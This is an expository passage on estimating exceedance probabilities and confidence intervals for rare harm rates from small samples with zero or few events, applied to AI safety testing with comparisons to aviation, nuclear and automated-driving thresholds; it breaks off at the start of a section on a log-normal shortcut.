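# Exceedance probabilities for rare harm rates estimated from small samples

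## The question and the basic statistics

An exceedance probability is the probability that an unknown quantity lies above a stated limit. In safety work, the quantity is usually the rate of some harmful event, and the evidence is often limited to a test or a record of use in which the event happened once or not at all.

In June 2013 the Canadian broadcaster CBC aired a dispute over the safety of a series of joints in an onshore gas pipeline. One side called their safety "absolute" because the site had no failure on record. The other replied that the risk could be "very small" but never zero. In *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, Breitung and Maes (2015) discussed this dispute and asked how small a failure rate one could reasonably claim, and with what confidence.

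Both sides had the same record in front of them. The usual estimate of a probability is the number of events divided by the number of opportunities, and with no events that estimate is exactly zero, however short the record. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, explain why this is a problem in practice: a probability of zero removes the event's consequences from the risk analysis altogether, no matter how bad they would be. (Staff of Canada's nuclear regulator filed both papers in November 2021, in a hearing on whether Bruce Power could restart four reactor units after future outages.)

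When no events have been observed, some analysts avoid an estimate of zero by assuming that one event has occurred or that the next trial will fail. Breitung and Maes object that these fixes make a clean record look almost the same as a record with one failure. For a thousand trials, assuming that the next trial will fail gives 1 in 1,001, while one actual failure gives 1 in 1,000. Breitung and Maes prefer an estimate of 1 in 1,002 for a clean record, which is barely different, but they apply the same rule to every count. One failure therefore gives 2 in 1,002, twice the estimate for a clean record.

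Tests of AI systems raise the same question. Suppose that a developer runs 1,000 independent test conversations and finds either no harmful output or one, and that the system must not produce harmful outputs more often than once in 1,000 conversations. Four terms describe the situation:

- The *harm rate*, written p, is the unknown long-run share of uses in which a defined harmful event occurs (or the number of such events per unit of exposure).
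- The *threshold*, t, is the harm rate that the system must not exceed, here 0.001. Whoever sets it has to do so before seeing the data, since anyone who already knows the result can pick a limit that the result will satisfy.
- The *count*, k, is the number of harmful events in n independent tests. Here n = 1,000 and k is 0 or 1.
- The *exceedance probability* is the probability, given the data and stated assumptions, that p is above t.

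### Models for counts

To get from k to a statement about p, one needs a model of how p produces counts. The binomial model is the standard choice when the evidence consists of separate tests that each end in harm or no harm. It assumes that every test has the same chance p of harm and that no test affects another. The probability of exactly k events in n tests is then

P(k events) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

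where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tests are the harmful ones. For a clean record the formula shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ.

A system with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 tests without a harmful event. That chance falls to 37% at a rate of 1 in 1,000, which is exactly the threshold, and to 5% at 3 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 100, it is about 1 in 23,000. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 100 but rather weak evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000.

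Other records have no natural "tests" to count. A fleet of vehicles covers miles, a deployed service runs for months, and an incident log may list events per million conversations. For these the Poisson model is more convenient. If events arrive independently at a constant rate λ per unit of exposure, and the exposure is E units, the expected number of events is λE and

P(k events) = e^(−λE) · (λE)ᵏ / k!

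The two models nearly coincide when n is large and p is small, with np in place of λE. Their probabilities for any set of counts differ by at most np², which is 0.001 at the threshold in the running example. The chance of a clean record there is 0.3677 under the binomial and 0.3679 under the Poisson. Breitung and Maes, who work with the binomial, call the Poisson analysis "entirely similar". The approximation fails when harm is common, so the binomial is necessary for a system that answers a third of the forbidden requests put to it.

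### Confidence intervals and posterior distributions

Statisticians have two main ways of expressing what a count reveals about p, and they attach different meanings to the word "95%".

A 95% confidence interval is a range made by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. This percentage is the method's *coverage*. The harm rate is fixed, and the interval changes from sample to sample. For zero events in 1,000 tests, a one-sided 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.003 (the "rule of three", 3/n). That interval includes the threshold of 0.001, so the test has not ruled out a harm rate above the threshold. But the interval does not give the probability of such a rate, because coverage describes how the method performs over many samples.

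The Bayesian approach assigns probabilities to the possible values of p. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what one believes about p before seeing the data, and updates it to a *posterior*, the distribution after seeing the data. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying the prior at each value of p by the probability of the observed data at that value, then rescaling so that the total is 1. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. The exceedance probability is the posterior probability that p is above t.

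For binomial data the arithmetic is easy if the prior is a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) is a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with height proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ and mean a/(a + b). The data contribute a factor pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two only adds exponents, so the result is another beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

In effect a and b act as imaginary earlier results, a harmful and b harmless, to which the real results are added on. (The Poisson model has a counterpart: a gamma prior with shape a and rate b becomes a gamma posterior with shape a + k and rate b + E.)

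Take the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every harm rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It is the prior that Breitung and Maes use, though by no means the only candidate, and with so few events the choice matters a good deal. After 1,000 tests with no event the posterior is Beta(1, 1001), and the probability above the threshold has a simple form:

P(p > t) = (1 − t)ⁿ⁺¹ = 0.999¹⁰⁰¹ ≈ 0.367

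After one event in a thousand tests, the posterior is Beta(2, 1000) and the exceedance probability is 0.735. Under the same prior, the probability before any testing was 0.999. A thousand tests without an event lower it substantially but still leave more than a one-in-three chance that the system is over its limit. For other counts and priors, any statistical package can compute the exceedance probability as the upper tail of the beta distribution at t.

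### Four quantities that people confuse

Reports of safety tests often fail to distinguish the exceedance probability from three related numbers. The table gives all four for the running example. Every row except the third depends on the uniform prior.

| Quantity | No event in 1,000 | One event in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm in the next single use | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| Chance that the harm rate exceeds 0.001 | 0.367 | 0.735 |
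| Chance of seeing this many events or fewer, if the harm rate were exactly 0.001 | 0.368 | 0.736 |
| Chance of at least one harm in the next 10,000 uses | 0.909 | 0.992 |

**The chance of harm in one use** is the average of p over the posterior, because p itself is unknown. After a clean record, this average is 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 1,002, which is slightly below the threshold t. But the posterior is wide, and it leaves a 37% chance that the true rate is above t. An average below t is therefore not enough to conclude that the system passes.

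**The chance of seeing so few events if the rate were t** is a probability about the data, given an assumed harm rate, whereas the exceedance probability is about the harm rate, given the data. Confusing them can matter even though they are almost equal in the table, because that agreement comes from the uniform prior. With another common prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), the exceedance probability after no harmful events drops to 0.157, while the chance of seeing so few events stays at 0.368 because it doesn't depend on a prior.

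**The chance of at least one harm in deployment** depends on both the harm rate and the volume of use. For a known harm rate p and m independent uses, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. A system with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the threshold, will still cause about 100 harmful events in a million uses. A system at twice the threshold has only about a 10% chance of causing any harm in 50 uses. A system that meets the threshold can therefore still cause harm, and a first week without harm is weak evidence that a system meets it.

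### Where thresholds come from

The calculation takes t as given. Somebody has to supply it, and older safety fields have done so in rather different ways.

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), puts the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure condition on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. British regulators derived this figure, the best known in aviation, by rough division during their work on Concorde. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, so they allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. The FAA does not accept the number alone as proof of compliance if experience indicates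 that the failure can occur.

The same step matters to anyone who tests for several kinds of harm separately. If each of ten categories has a limit of 1 harmful use in 1,000, the total can be as high as 1 in 100.

A footnote in the European Union's 2022 approval rules for automated driving systems suggests an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on existing data on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March without changing the figure.

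Under the safety goals of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which are a policy statement and not a regulation, an average nearby person's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of prompt death from all other accidents. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts that in 1980 an advisory committee proposed a goal of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for large-scale melting of the fuel. The committee added a separate limit on large releases of radioactivity after a melt because it recognized that it would be very hard to demonstrate, with very high confidence, a melt frequency much below that goal.

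General-purpose AI has few figures of this sort. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that developers' biosafety frameworks most often use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. These thresholds are easier to assess than quantitative limits on the likelihood or severity of an outcome, but they measure risk less directly. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues for stating risk tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time. Its example is a less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year, with X and Y unspecified.

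One developer, xAI, has published numerical limits. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI's framework called for its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. xAI (2026) has since issued a newer framework, so these limits are best read as its 2025 position. No regulator appears to have set a numerical harm rate for general-purpose models as of late 2026, and the nearest regulatory equivalent is the European driving figure.

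xAI's limits also concern performance on a chosen set of questions, which may be far from the share of real uses that end in harm. And they are loose enough for a small test to settle. If a model answered none of 100 restricted queries, the uniform prior would give a probability of about 0.6% that its answer rate on such queries exceeds 1 in 20. Against the European driving criterion, by contrast, 1,000 hours without a fatality would leave the exceedance probability at 0.9999, which is practically where the uniform prior had put it before the first hour.

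## Upper limits from zero or a few events

### The zero-event limit

An upper limit marks the point above which a test result makes harm rates implausible. For a clean record, one needs only the chance of seeing no event, (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% limit is the harm rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The nth root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), and so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

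For 1,000 tests this comes to 0.00299, or 0.299%.

Taking logarithms of the equation above gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is close to 2.996/n. Rounding up gives the rule of three, 3/n. The rule is slightly cautious because its limit is always higher than the exact one. The difference is small even for 30 tests (10% against 9.5%) and negligible for 1,000 (0.300% against 0.299%). The Poisson model leads to the same rule, with exposure in place of n. For example, a fleet that covers a million miles without a harmful event has an upper limit of about three events per million miles.

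Suppose a tester reports "the harm rate is at most 0.299%" whenever 1,000 tests produce no harm. If the true rate is 0.299% or lower, the report is correct. If the true rate is higher, 1,000 tests produce no harm less than 5% of the time, so the tester makes a false report less than 5% of the time, which is why the limit is labeled "95%".

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in their 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated the lesson for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when some surgeons were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications.

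*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to red-team tests of AI, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful outputs. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the upper limit is 0.57%. For 2,100 prompts, the largest test suite in that review, the limit is 0.14%, still above the 0.1% threshold in the running example. According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two thousand runs of a model typically produce no failure, "but zero is not a rate". The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15% for such a result.

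If the tests produce k events, the upper limit is the harm rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer is 5%. For 1,000 tests, the limit is 0.473% after one event and 0.774% after three.

### Six ways to build an interval

Most software reports a two-sided interval, which can be calculated in several ways. The formulas below all aim for 95% coverage, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. In them, p̂ is the observed share k/n, X is the number of events that a repeat of the test would produce, and z is 1.96, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean.

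The **Wald** interval is the familiar "plus or minus" formula from introductory textbooks:

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The Wald interval treats the observed share as normally distributed around the true rate and estimates the spread from that share. With no events in 1,000 tests, the estimated spread is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0, wrongly implying that the tests proved the system harmless. The interval also shrinks to a point when every test produces an event. In *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in text from language models, one example has 180 failures in 180 attempts, so its Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%.

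The **Clopper–Pearson** interval extends the zero-event calculation to any count. Its two ends solve

P(X ≤ k) = 0.025 at the upper end, and P(X ≥ k) = 0.025 at the lower end

Software computes the ends of the interval from beta distributions. The upper end is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k), and the lower end is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), or zero if k = 0. Statisticians call this interval "exact" because it uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its coverage is never below 95%. For the one-sided version, Scholz (2007) uses "exact" more strictly, to mean that the lowest coverage over all possible true rates equals the stated level.

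This guarantee makes the intervals wider. Because counts are whole numbers, coverage cannot be exactly 95% at every true rate, and it is higher than that at most of them. If the true rate is 0.1%, about 98% of Clopper–Pearson intervals from 1,000 tests contain it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the lower limit stays at an uninformative zero when a test finds no harmful output. That matters to someone who wants to show that a model is unsafe, but it does not affect the upper limit.

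The **mid-P** interval removes some of the excess width by counting only half of the probability of the observed count. Its upper end solves

P(X < k) + ½ · P(X = k) = 0.025

When no harmful events are observed, this becomes ½(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, which has the same solution as the one-sided equation above, 0.299%. But the method no longer guarantees the intended coverage. A system with a harm rate just above 0.299% gets through 1,000 tests without a harmful event almost 5% of the time, twice the 2.5% error intended for the upper limit.

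The **Wilson** interval keeps the normal approximation but repairs the Wald interval's main fault. It includes every harm rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p, and it computes the standard deviation from p instead of from p̂. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] · √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

With zero events, the interval's upper limit is z²/(n + z²), or about 3.84/n. The interval's main weakness is its lower limit, which is too high when the count is one, two or three. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that coverage can drop to about 84% when the true rate is very close to zero. With 1,000 tests, this happens at a true rate of about 0.018%, where a single event puts the whole interval above the true rate and so overstates the harm.

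The **Agresti–Coull** interval is a simplification for classroom use. It adds about two harmful and two harmless results to the data and then applies the Wald formula. More precisely, it sets ñ = n + z² and p̃ = (k + z²/2)/ñ, and the interval is

p̃ ± z · √(p̃(1 − p̃)/ñ)

The added results keep the interval from shrinking to zero width when no harmful events are observed, but the two imaginary harmful events have a large effect when the real count is zero or one. The interval is therefore too wide for rare events, and its lower end can be negative.

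The **Jeffreys** interval is built from a Bayesian posterior, Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), which follows from a Beta(½, ½) prior. It runs from the posterior's 2.5% point to its 97.5% point, except that the lower end is zero when k = 0. It lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval and closely resembles the mid-P interval for most counts. At k = 0, its upper end is too low to give the intended coverage. For 1,000 tests the upper end is 0.251%, but a system with a rate just above that produces no events 8% of the time, rather than the intended 2.5%. Brown and colleagues correct this by using the Clopper–Pearson limit whenever the count is zero.

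The table gives the results for 1,000 tests, in percent. The threshold in the running example is 0.1%.

| Method | No event | One event | Three events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 to 0 | −0.096 to 0.296 | −0.039 to 0.639 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 0.368 | 0.003 to 0.556 | 0.062 to 0.874 |
| Mid-P | 0 to 0.299 | 0.005 to 0.492 | 0.076 to 0.814 |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.383 | 0.018 to 0.564 | 0.102 to 0.878 |
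| Agresti–Coull | −0.079 to 0.462 | −0.042 to 0.624 | 0.058 to 0.922 |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 0.251 | 0.011 to 0.466 | 0.085 to 0.798 |
| One-sided 95% upper limit (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.299 | 0.473 | 0.774 |

Apart from the Wald interval, every method gives an upper end well above the threshold for all three counts, so none of them would show that the system's rate is below it. After three events, the Wilson interval lies just above 0.1%, which would count as evidence that the system exceeds its threshold, but all the other intervals include 0.1%. Brown and colleagues propose a correction for counts this small that moves the Wilson interval's lower end down to 0.082%, so that it also includes 0.1%.

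### One-sided and two-sided limits

Two people can compute exact binomial 95% limits from the same clean record and report different values, 0.299% and 0.368%. The higher figure is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end. After a clean record the lower end is zero, and no rate can be below zero, so only the 2.5% at the upper end applies. The upper end therefore solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, which makes it a one-sided 97.5% limit, or roughly 3.7/n.

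GraphPad, which makes the statistics program Prism, warns users in *the meaning of 95 confidence when the numerator is zero* that the program's "95%" interval for a zero count gives 97.5% confidence. The resulting upper limit isn't wrong, but the convention alone makes it almost a quarter higher than a rule-of-three limit someone might compare it with from another test.

The upper end of a 90% Clopper–Pearson interval is the one-sided 95% upper limit, which is useful when a program offers only two-sided intervals. Using the upper end of a 90% interval this way is risky with other methods. After 1,000 tests with no events, the upper end of the 90% Wilson interval is 0.270%, but a system with a rate just above that has a 6.7% chance of producing no events in 1,000 tests, rather than 5%. For the Jeffreys interval, the upper end is 0.192% and the corresponding chance is almost 15%.

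### How often the intervals capture the true rate

Brown and colleagues calculated coverage directly from the binomial probabilities. They found that the Wald interval can be unreliable in larger samples as well as in small ones, where the problem is well known. If the true rate is 0.5%, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval rises slowly with sample size to 94.5% at 591 tests, then drops to 79.2% at 592.

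A single extra test has this effect because it affects every sample with exactly one event. The Wald interval around one event just reaches the true rate of 0.5% at 591 tests and just misses it at 592. About 15% of samples of this size contain exactly one event, and their intervals all stop covering the true rate at once. Coverage then recovers to 94.8% at 953 tests and falls to 85.2% at 954, where the interval around two events stops reaching the true rate.

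Coverage is worse in the running example. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, 1,000 tests produce no events 37% of the time. The Wald interval then runs from 0 to 0 and misses the true rate, so its coverage is only 63%. At that rate, the Wilson interval has 92% coverage and the other four methods have about 98%.

Textbooks usually give conditions for using the Wald interval, and Brown and colleagues examined those in eleven popular texts. One common condition is that np, the expected number of events, should be at least 5. Researchers can't check this because they don't know p. Meeting the condition is also not enough, because coverage can still fall to 87.5% or lower, even in very large samples.

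Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, those two and the Agresti–Coull interval perform similarly, and they recommend Agresti–Coull because it is the easiest to present. They call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend it only when guaranteed coverage is required.

Commenting on the paper by Brown and colleagues, George Casella argued that a 95% interval should cover the true value at least 95% of the time. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta also preferred too much coverage to too little, and pointed to refined exact intervals that keep this guarantee but are narrower than Clopper–Pearson intervals. Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are only approximately true, so "95%" is best read as "about 95%". They added that the refined intervals could be 8% to 10% longer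 than the ones they recommend, and they did not consider that difference negligible.

For a safety threshold, Casella, Corcoran and Mehta have the better case. An upper end that is too low can lead someone to accept a dangerous system, while a lower end that is too high leads only to excess caution. Brown and colleagues judged the methods mainly by two-sided coverage, in which an error at one end can offset an error at the other, and they acknowledge that the Wilson interval depends on this. The criticism that Clopper–Pearson is wasteful also fails when no harm is observed. After 1,000 clean tests, a one-sided method that limits its error to 5% at every harm rate cannot give a limit below 0.299%, the Clopper–Pearson value, because a system with a harm rate just above the lower limit would produce that clean result more than 5% of the time. When the count is zero or near zero and the decision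 depends on the upper end, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is the sensible default.

### Precision relative to the rate

McGrath and Burke (2023), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, argue that coverage alone is a poor test of an interval, since an interval can contain the true rate and still be useless. If the true rate is one in a million, an interval from 0 to 0.04% contains it but extends to about 400 times its value. A margin of error of 5 percentage points may be reasonable for a rate of 10%, but makes no sense for a rate of 0.1%. They therefore divide the margin of error (half the interval's width) by the rate, and recommend keeping this *relative margin of error* between 0.1 and 0.5. A higher value makes the interval too vague, while a lower one is likely to require a larger sample than the study needs.

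Coverage differs much less between the methods under this requirement. At a rate of one in a million, a relative margin of about 0.5 takes 16 million trials. With that many, coverage is 94.0% for the Wald interval, 95.7% for both Wilson and Agresti–Coull, and 96.9% for Clopper–Pearson. The Wald interval's worst failures occur in samples too small for any method to give a useful estimate.

McGrath and Burke also asked how many trials each method needs before its coverage stays within one percentage point of 95%, and its relative margin at or below 0.5, for all larger samples. At a rate of 0.1%, the Wilson interval needs about 26,000 trials, Agresti–Coull 37,000, Wald 74,000 and Clopper–Pearson 100,000.

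Their case studies show how the relative margin of error depends on the number of events. In one vaccine trial, 8 of 21,720 vaccinated participants developed COVID-19, giving a relative margin of 0.69, which they consider too wide. Commercial jets had 23 accidents in 21.6 million departures in 2021, giving a relative margin of 0.40, which they consider acceptable. For rare events, the relative margin of a Wald interval is close to 1.96/√k, where k is the number of events, regardless of sample size, so a margin of 0.5 requires about 15 events.

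A test with no events or one event is far from that region, so the agreement among methods doesn't extend to it. With one event the relative margin is almost 2, and with none it is undefined because the estimated rate is zero. McGrath and Burke's standard suits estimating the harm rate, but it is stricter than necessary for checking whether the rate is below a threshold. A test with no events can still show that the rate is below 0.1% if the test is large enough. With no events in 3,000 trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit is just under 0.1%.

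### Small tests of language models

Many tests of language models have far fewer than 1,000 items, because expert-written questions are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, examined which intervals work at that scale. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation. For pass-or-fail questions, the CLT interval is the Wald interval.

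In their basic experiment, they drew 100 true success rates uniformly from 0 to 1. For each rate they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They built intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. Besides the Wald, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, they tried a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior and the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results to measure how much the estimate varies.

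The Wilson and Bayesian intervals kept close to their stated coverage even in the smallest tests, while the Wald and bootstrap intervals fell short. With 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals captured the true rate 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger in smaller tests. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval, and note that either takes only a line or two of code. They don't name a sample size above which the Wald interval is safe to use, because that depends on the circumstances and the Wilson and Bayesian intervals do no worse in large samples.

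The advice against the Wald interval and the bootstrap certainly applies to rare harms. Resampling a clean record produces only clean records, so the bootstrap interval also shrinks to the single point zero. The evidence for the recommended methods is less direct. In simulations where all rates are equally likely, only about one draw in a thousand is below 0.1%. Further simulations used rates clustered around one-sixth, one-half and five-sixths, or fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. None of them concentrated on rates near 0.1%, and averages over such a wide range provide little evidence about the interval's upper end after a clean record.

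Both recommended methods do well with zero or a few events. For 0 events in 1,000 tests, the upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval is 0.383%, and that of the Bayesian interval is 0.368%, the same as Clopper–Pearson to three decimals. The Bayesian and Clopper–Pearson limits match because the uniform prior leads to Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), while the Clopper–Pearson upper end comes from Beta(k + 1, n − k), which is almost the same distribution when n is large.

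### What an upper limit does not say

An upper limit does not give the probability that the harm rate is above the threshold. Suppose another system has 3 harmful events in 2,590 tests. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.299%, the same as for the system with no events in 1,000. Under a uniform prior, however, the probability that its harm rate exceeds 0.1% is 0.74, compared with 0.37 for the system with no events.

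The two systems differ because the upper limit depends only on the harm rate at which so few events would have a 5% chance of occurring, while the exceedance probability depends on how plausible the rates above 0.1% are, taken together, compared with those below it. That comparison requires a prior or something that serves the same purpose.

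## Turning a confidence interval into an exceedance probability

### Why 95% confidence is not a 5% chance

After 1,000 tests without harm, the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the harm rate runs from 0 to about 0.3%. The remaining 5% is the method's error rate over repeated samples, not the probability that this system's harm rate is above 0.3%. Among systems with a clean record, the share with a rate above 0.3% can be almost any value.

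Suppose two laboratories each run 1,000 tests on every one of many systems. Bad systems have a harm rate of 0.5% and good ones have a rate of 0.01%, so a bad system gets through the tests without harm 0.7% of the time and a good one 90% of the time. One in ten systems is bad at the first laboratory, and 99 in 100 are bad at the second. For a system with no harm in its tests, both laboratories report the same upper limit of 0.3%, and the method's coverage is above 95% at both. But the chance that such a system's harm rate exceeds the limit is 0.08% at the first laboratory and 42% at the second.

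The laboratories' mix of systems serves as a prior, and a prior is needed to conclude that the rate has a 5% probability of being above the 95% limit. Under a uniform prior, that probability is 4.99%, so the conclusion is almost exactly right for someone who holds that prior. Someone who doesn't want to choose a prior can instead use confidence levels as a measure of support for a claim.

### Stacking limits of every level

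A confidence interval gives limits for only one confidence level. To assess a threshold of 0.1%, one can vary the level until the limit equals the threshold. For 1,000 tests with no harm observed, the one-sided upper limits are as follows.

| Confidence level | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.069% |
| 63.2% | 0.100% |
| 80% | 0.161% |
| 90% | 0.230% |
| 95% | 0.299% |
| 99% | 0.459% |

The limit equals the threshold at a level of 63.2%. That leaves 36.8% as the confidence that the harm rate is above 0.1%.

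The upper limits at all confidence levels from 0 to 100% together form a *confidence distribution*. Singh, Xie and Strawderman (2007), in *Confidence distribution (CD)*, define it as a distribution, calculated from the data, whose quantiles are the upper ends of one-sided confidence intervals. Its 95% point is the 95% upper limit, and its median is the 50% upper limit. Formally, let C(p) be the confidence that the harm rate is at most p. C at the true rate must fall below 0.05 in 5% of repeated samples, below 0.5 in half of them, and likewise for every other value.

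A confidence distribution can meet this requirement exactly for the average of a continuous measurement, but not for a count, because counts are whole numbers and so C can take only a few values. Thornton and Xie (2020), in *Bridging Bayesian, frequentist and fiducial inferences using confidence distributions*, therefore use a pair of distributions for binomial data, one erring in each direction.

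The pair comes from the two ends of the Clopper–Pearson interval. At confidence level γ, the one-sided upper limit solves P(X ≤ k) = 1 − γ, where X is the number of events in n tests. If that limit is exactly t, the confidence left over for rates above t is P(X ≤ k) calculated at the rate t. The one-sided lower limit solves P(X ≥ k) = 1 − γ. If that limit is exactly t, the confidence that the rate is above t is γ itself, which equals P(X < k). So:

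- the upper limits form the distribution Beta(k + 1, n − k), with exceedance P(X ≤ k | t)
- the lower limits form the distribution Beta(k, n − k + 1), with exceedance P(X < k | t)

The exceedance probability lies between these two figures. The table shows both figures for the running example, their average, and the posterior probability under a uniform prior.

| Exceedance figure for t = 0.1% | No event in 1,000 | One event in 1,000 |
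|---|---|---|
| Lower end, P(X < k) | 0 | 0.368 |
| Average of the two ends | 0.184 | 0.552 |
| Upper end, P(X ≤ k) | 0.368 | 0.736 |
| Posterior, uniform prior | 0.367 | 0.735 |

With no events, the lower end is zero because a harm rate of zero can't be ruled out at any confidence level. The width of the bracket is the probability of the observed count when the harm rate equals the threshold, which happens to be about 0.368 in both columns. The bracket narrows as the expected count grows, and for 100 events in 100,000 tests it runs only from 0.49 to 0.53.

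The average of the pair is called the *half-corrected* confidence distribution because it counts half of the probability of the observed result. Rickert, in *A First Look at Confidence Distributions*, takes it from a textbook by Tore Schweder and Nils Lid Hjort and calculates it for 8 successes in 20 trials. It gives one number instead of two, but its coverage is only approximate. Thornton and Xie return to the pair when they need guaranteed coverage in a finite sample.

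In *Computing with Confidence*, Ferson, Balch and colleagues (2013) developed structures of this kind, called confidence boxes, for engineers who want to carry confidence intervals through later calculations. According to the web page *consonant c boxes*, the box for a binomial rate has the same form as a model by the statistician Peter Walley that uses a set of priors. The set contains every beta prior whose two parameters add up to 1, which gives each prior the weight of one imaginary test. Each of these priors, including the Jeffreys prior, leads to a posterior inside the bracket.

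The uniform prior has a total weight of two imaginary tests, but its posterior also falls inside the bracket, just below the upper end. It gives the same exceedance probability as the upper end would after one more harmless test. When there are already a thousand tests, one more lowers that probability by only about 0.0004.

### Working back from a published interval

If a report gives the count k and the sample size n, its interval is unnecessary, because any spreadsheet can compute the bracket from them. For one event in 1,000 tests, BINOM.DIST(1, 1000, 0.001, TRUE) returns the upper end, 0.736, and replacing the first 1 with 0 returns the lower end. But many reports give only a percentage and an interval, so the reader must first recover k and n.

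Converting a confidence interval into an exceedance probability requires knowing the method and the confidence level, including whether the interval is one-sided. If the report doesn't name the method, the reader can usually identify it from the lower end of the interval. For one event in 1,000, the upper ends of the Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals are almost the same, at 0.556% and 0.564%, but the lower ends are 0.0025% and 0.018%. A Wald interval is symmetric around the estimate unless it is cut off at zero. The page *Confidence intervals for Bernoulli trials* lists formulas for several methods, which the reader can try until one reproduces the published figures.

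For a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate of a rare event, the ratio of the upper end to the lower end depends almost entirely on the number of events observed. That count and the upper end together determine the sample size.

| Events | Upper end divided by lower end | Upper end times n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 5.57 |
| 2 | 30 | 7.22 |
| 3 | 14 | 8.77 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 11.67 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 18.39 |

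For example, a published rate of 0.1% might have an interval from 0.0025% to 0.556%. The upper end is 222 times the lower end, which indicates a single event. Dividing 5.57 by the upper end, 0.00556, gives 1,002, so the sample size was about 1,000. The exceedance probability for a threshold of 0.1% is then between 0.37 and 0.74.

When no harms were observed, the interval is harder to decode because every method gives a lower end of zero. If a report states "0% (95% interval 0 to 0.37%)" without a sample size, four methods could have produced that upper end, each from a different number of tests.

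| Method assumed | Tests implied | Upper end of the exceedance bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, two-sided | 995 | 0.37 |
| Wilson, two-sided | 1,034 | 0.36 |
| Clopper–Pearson, one-sided | 808 | 0.45 |
| Jeffreys, two-sided | 677 | 0.51 |

A wrong guess about the method can therefore change the answer from about one in three to one in two. It's better to ask the authors for the count.

Sometimes there is no simple count to recover, for instance because the tests were weighted or the rate came from a fitted model. The interval then gives only rough bounds on the confidence that the rate exceeds the threshold. If the threshold lies above a two-sided 95% interval, that confidence is below 2.5%. If the threshold lies inside the interval, the confidence is somewhere between 2.5% and 97.5%.

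### The log-normal shortcut

An analyst who has only the two ends may prefer to fit a curve through them and read the exceedance probability off the curve. A log-normal curve, which is a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, looks like a natural choice because it can't go below zero. For the published interval of 0.0025% to 0.556%, the calculation runs:

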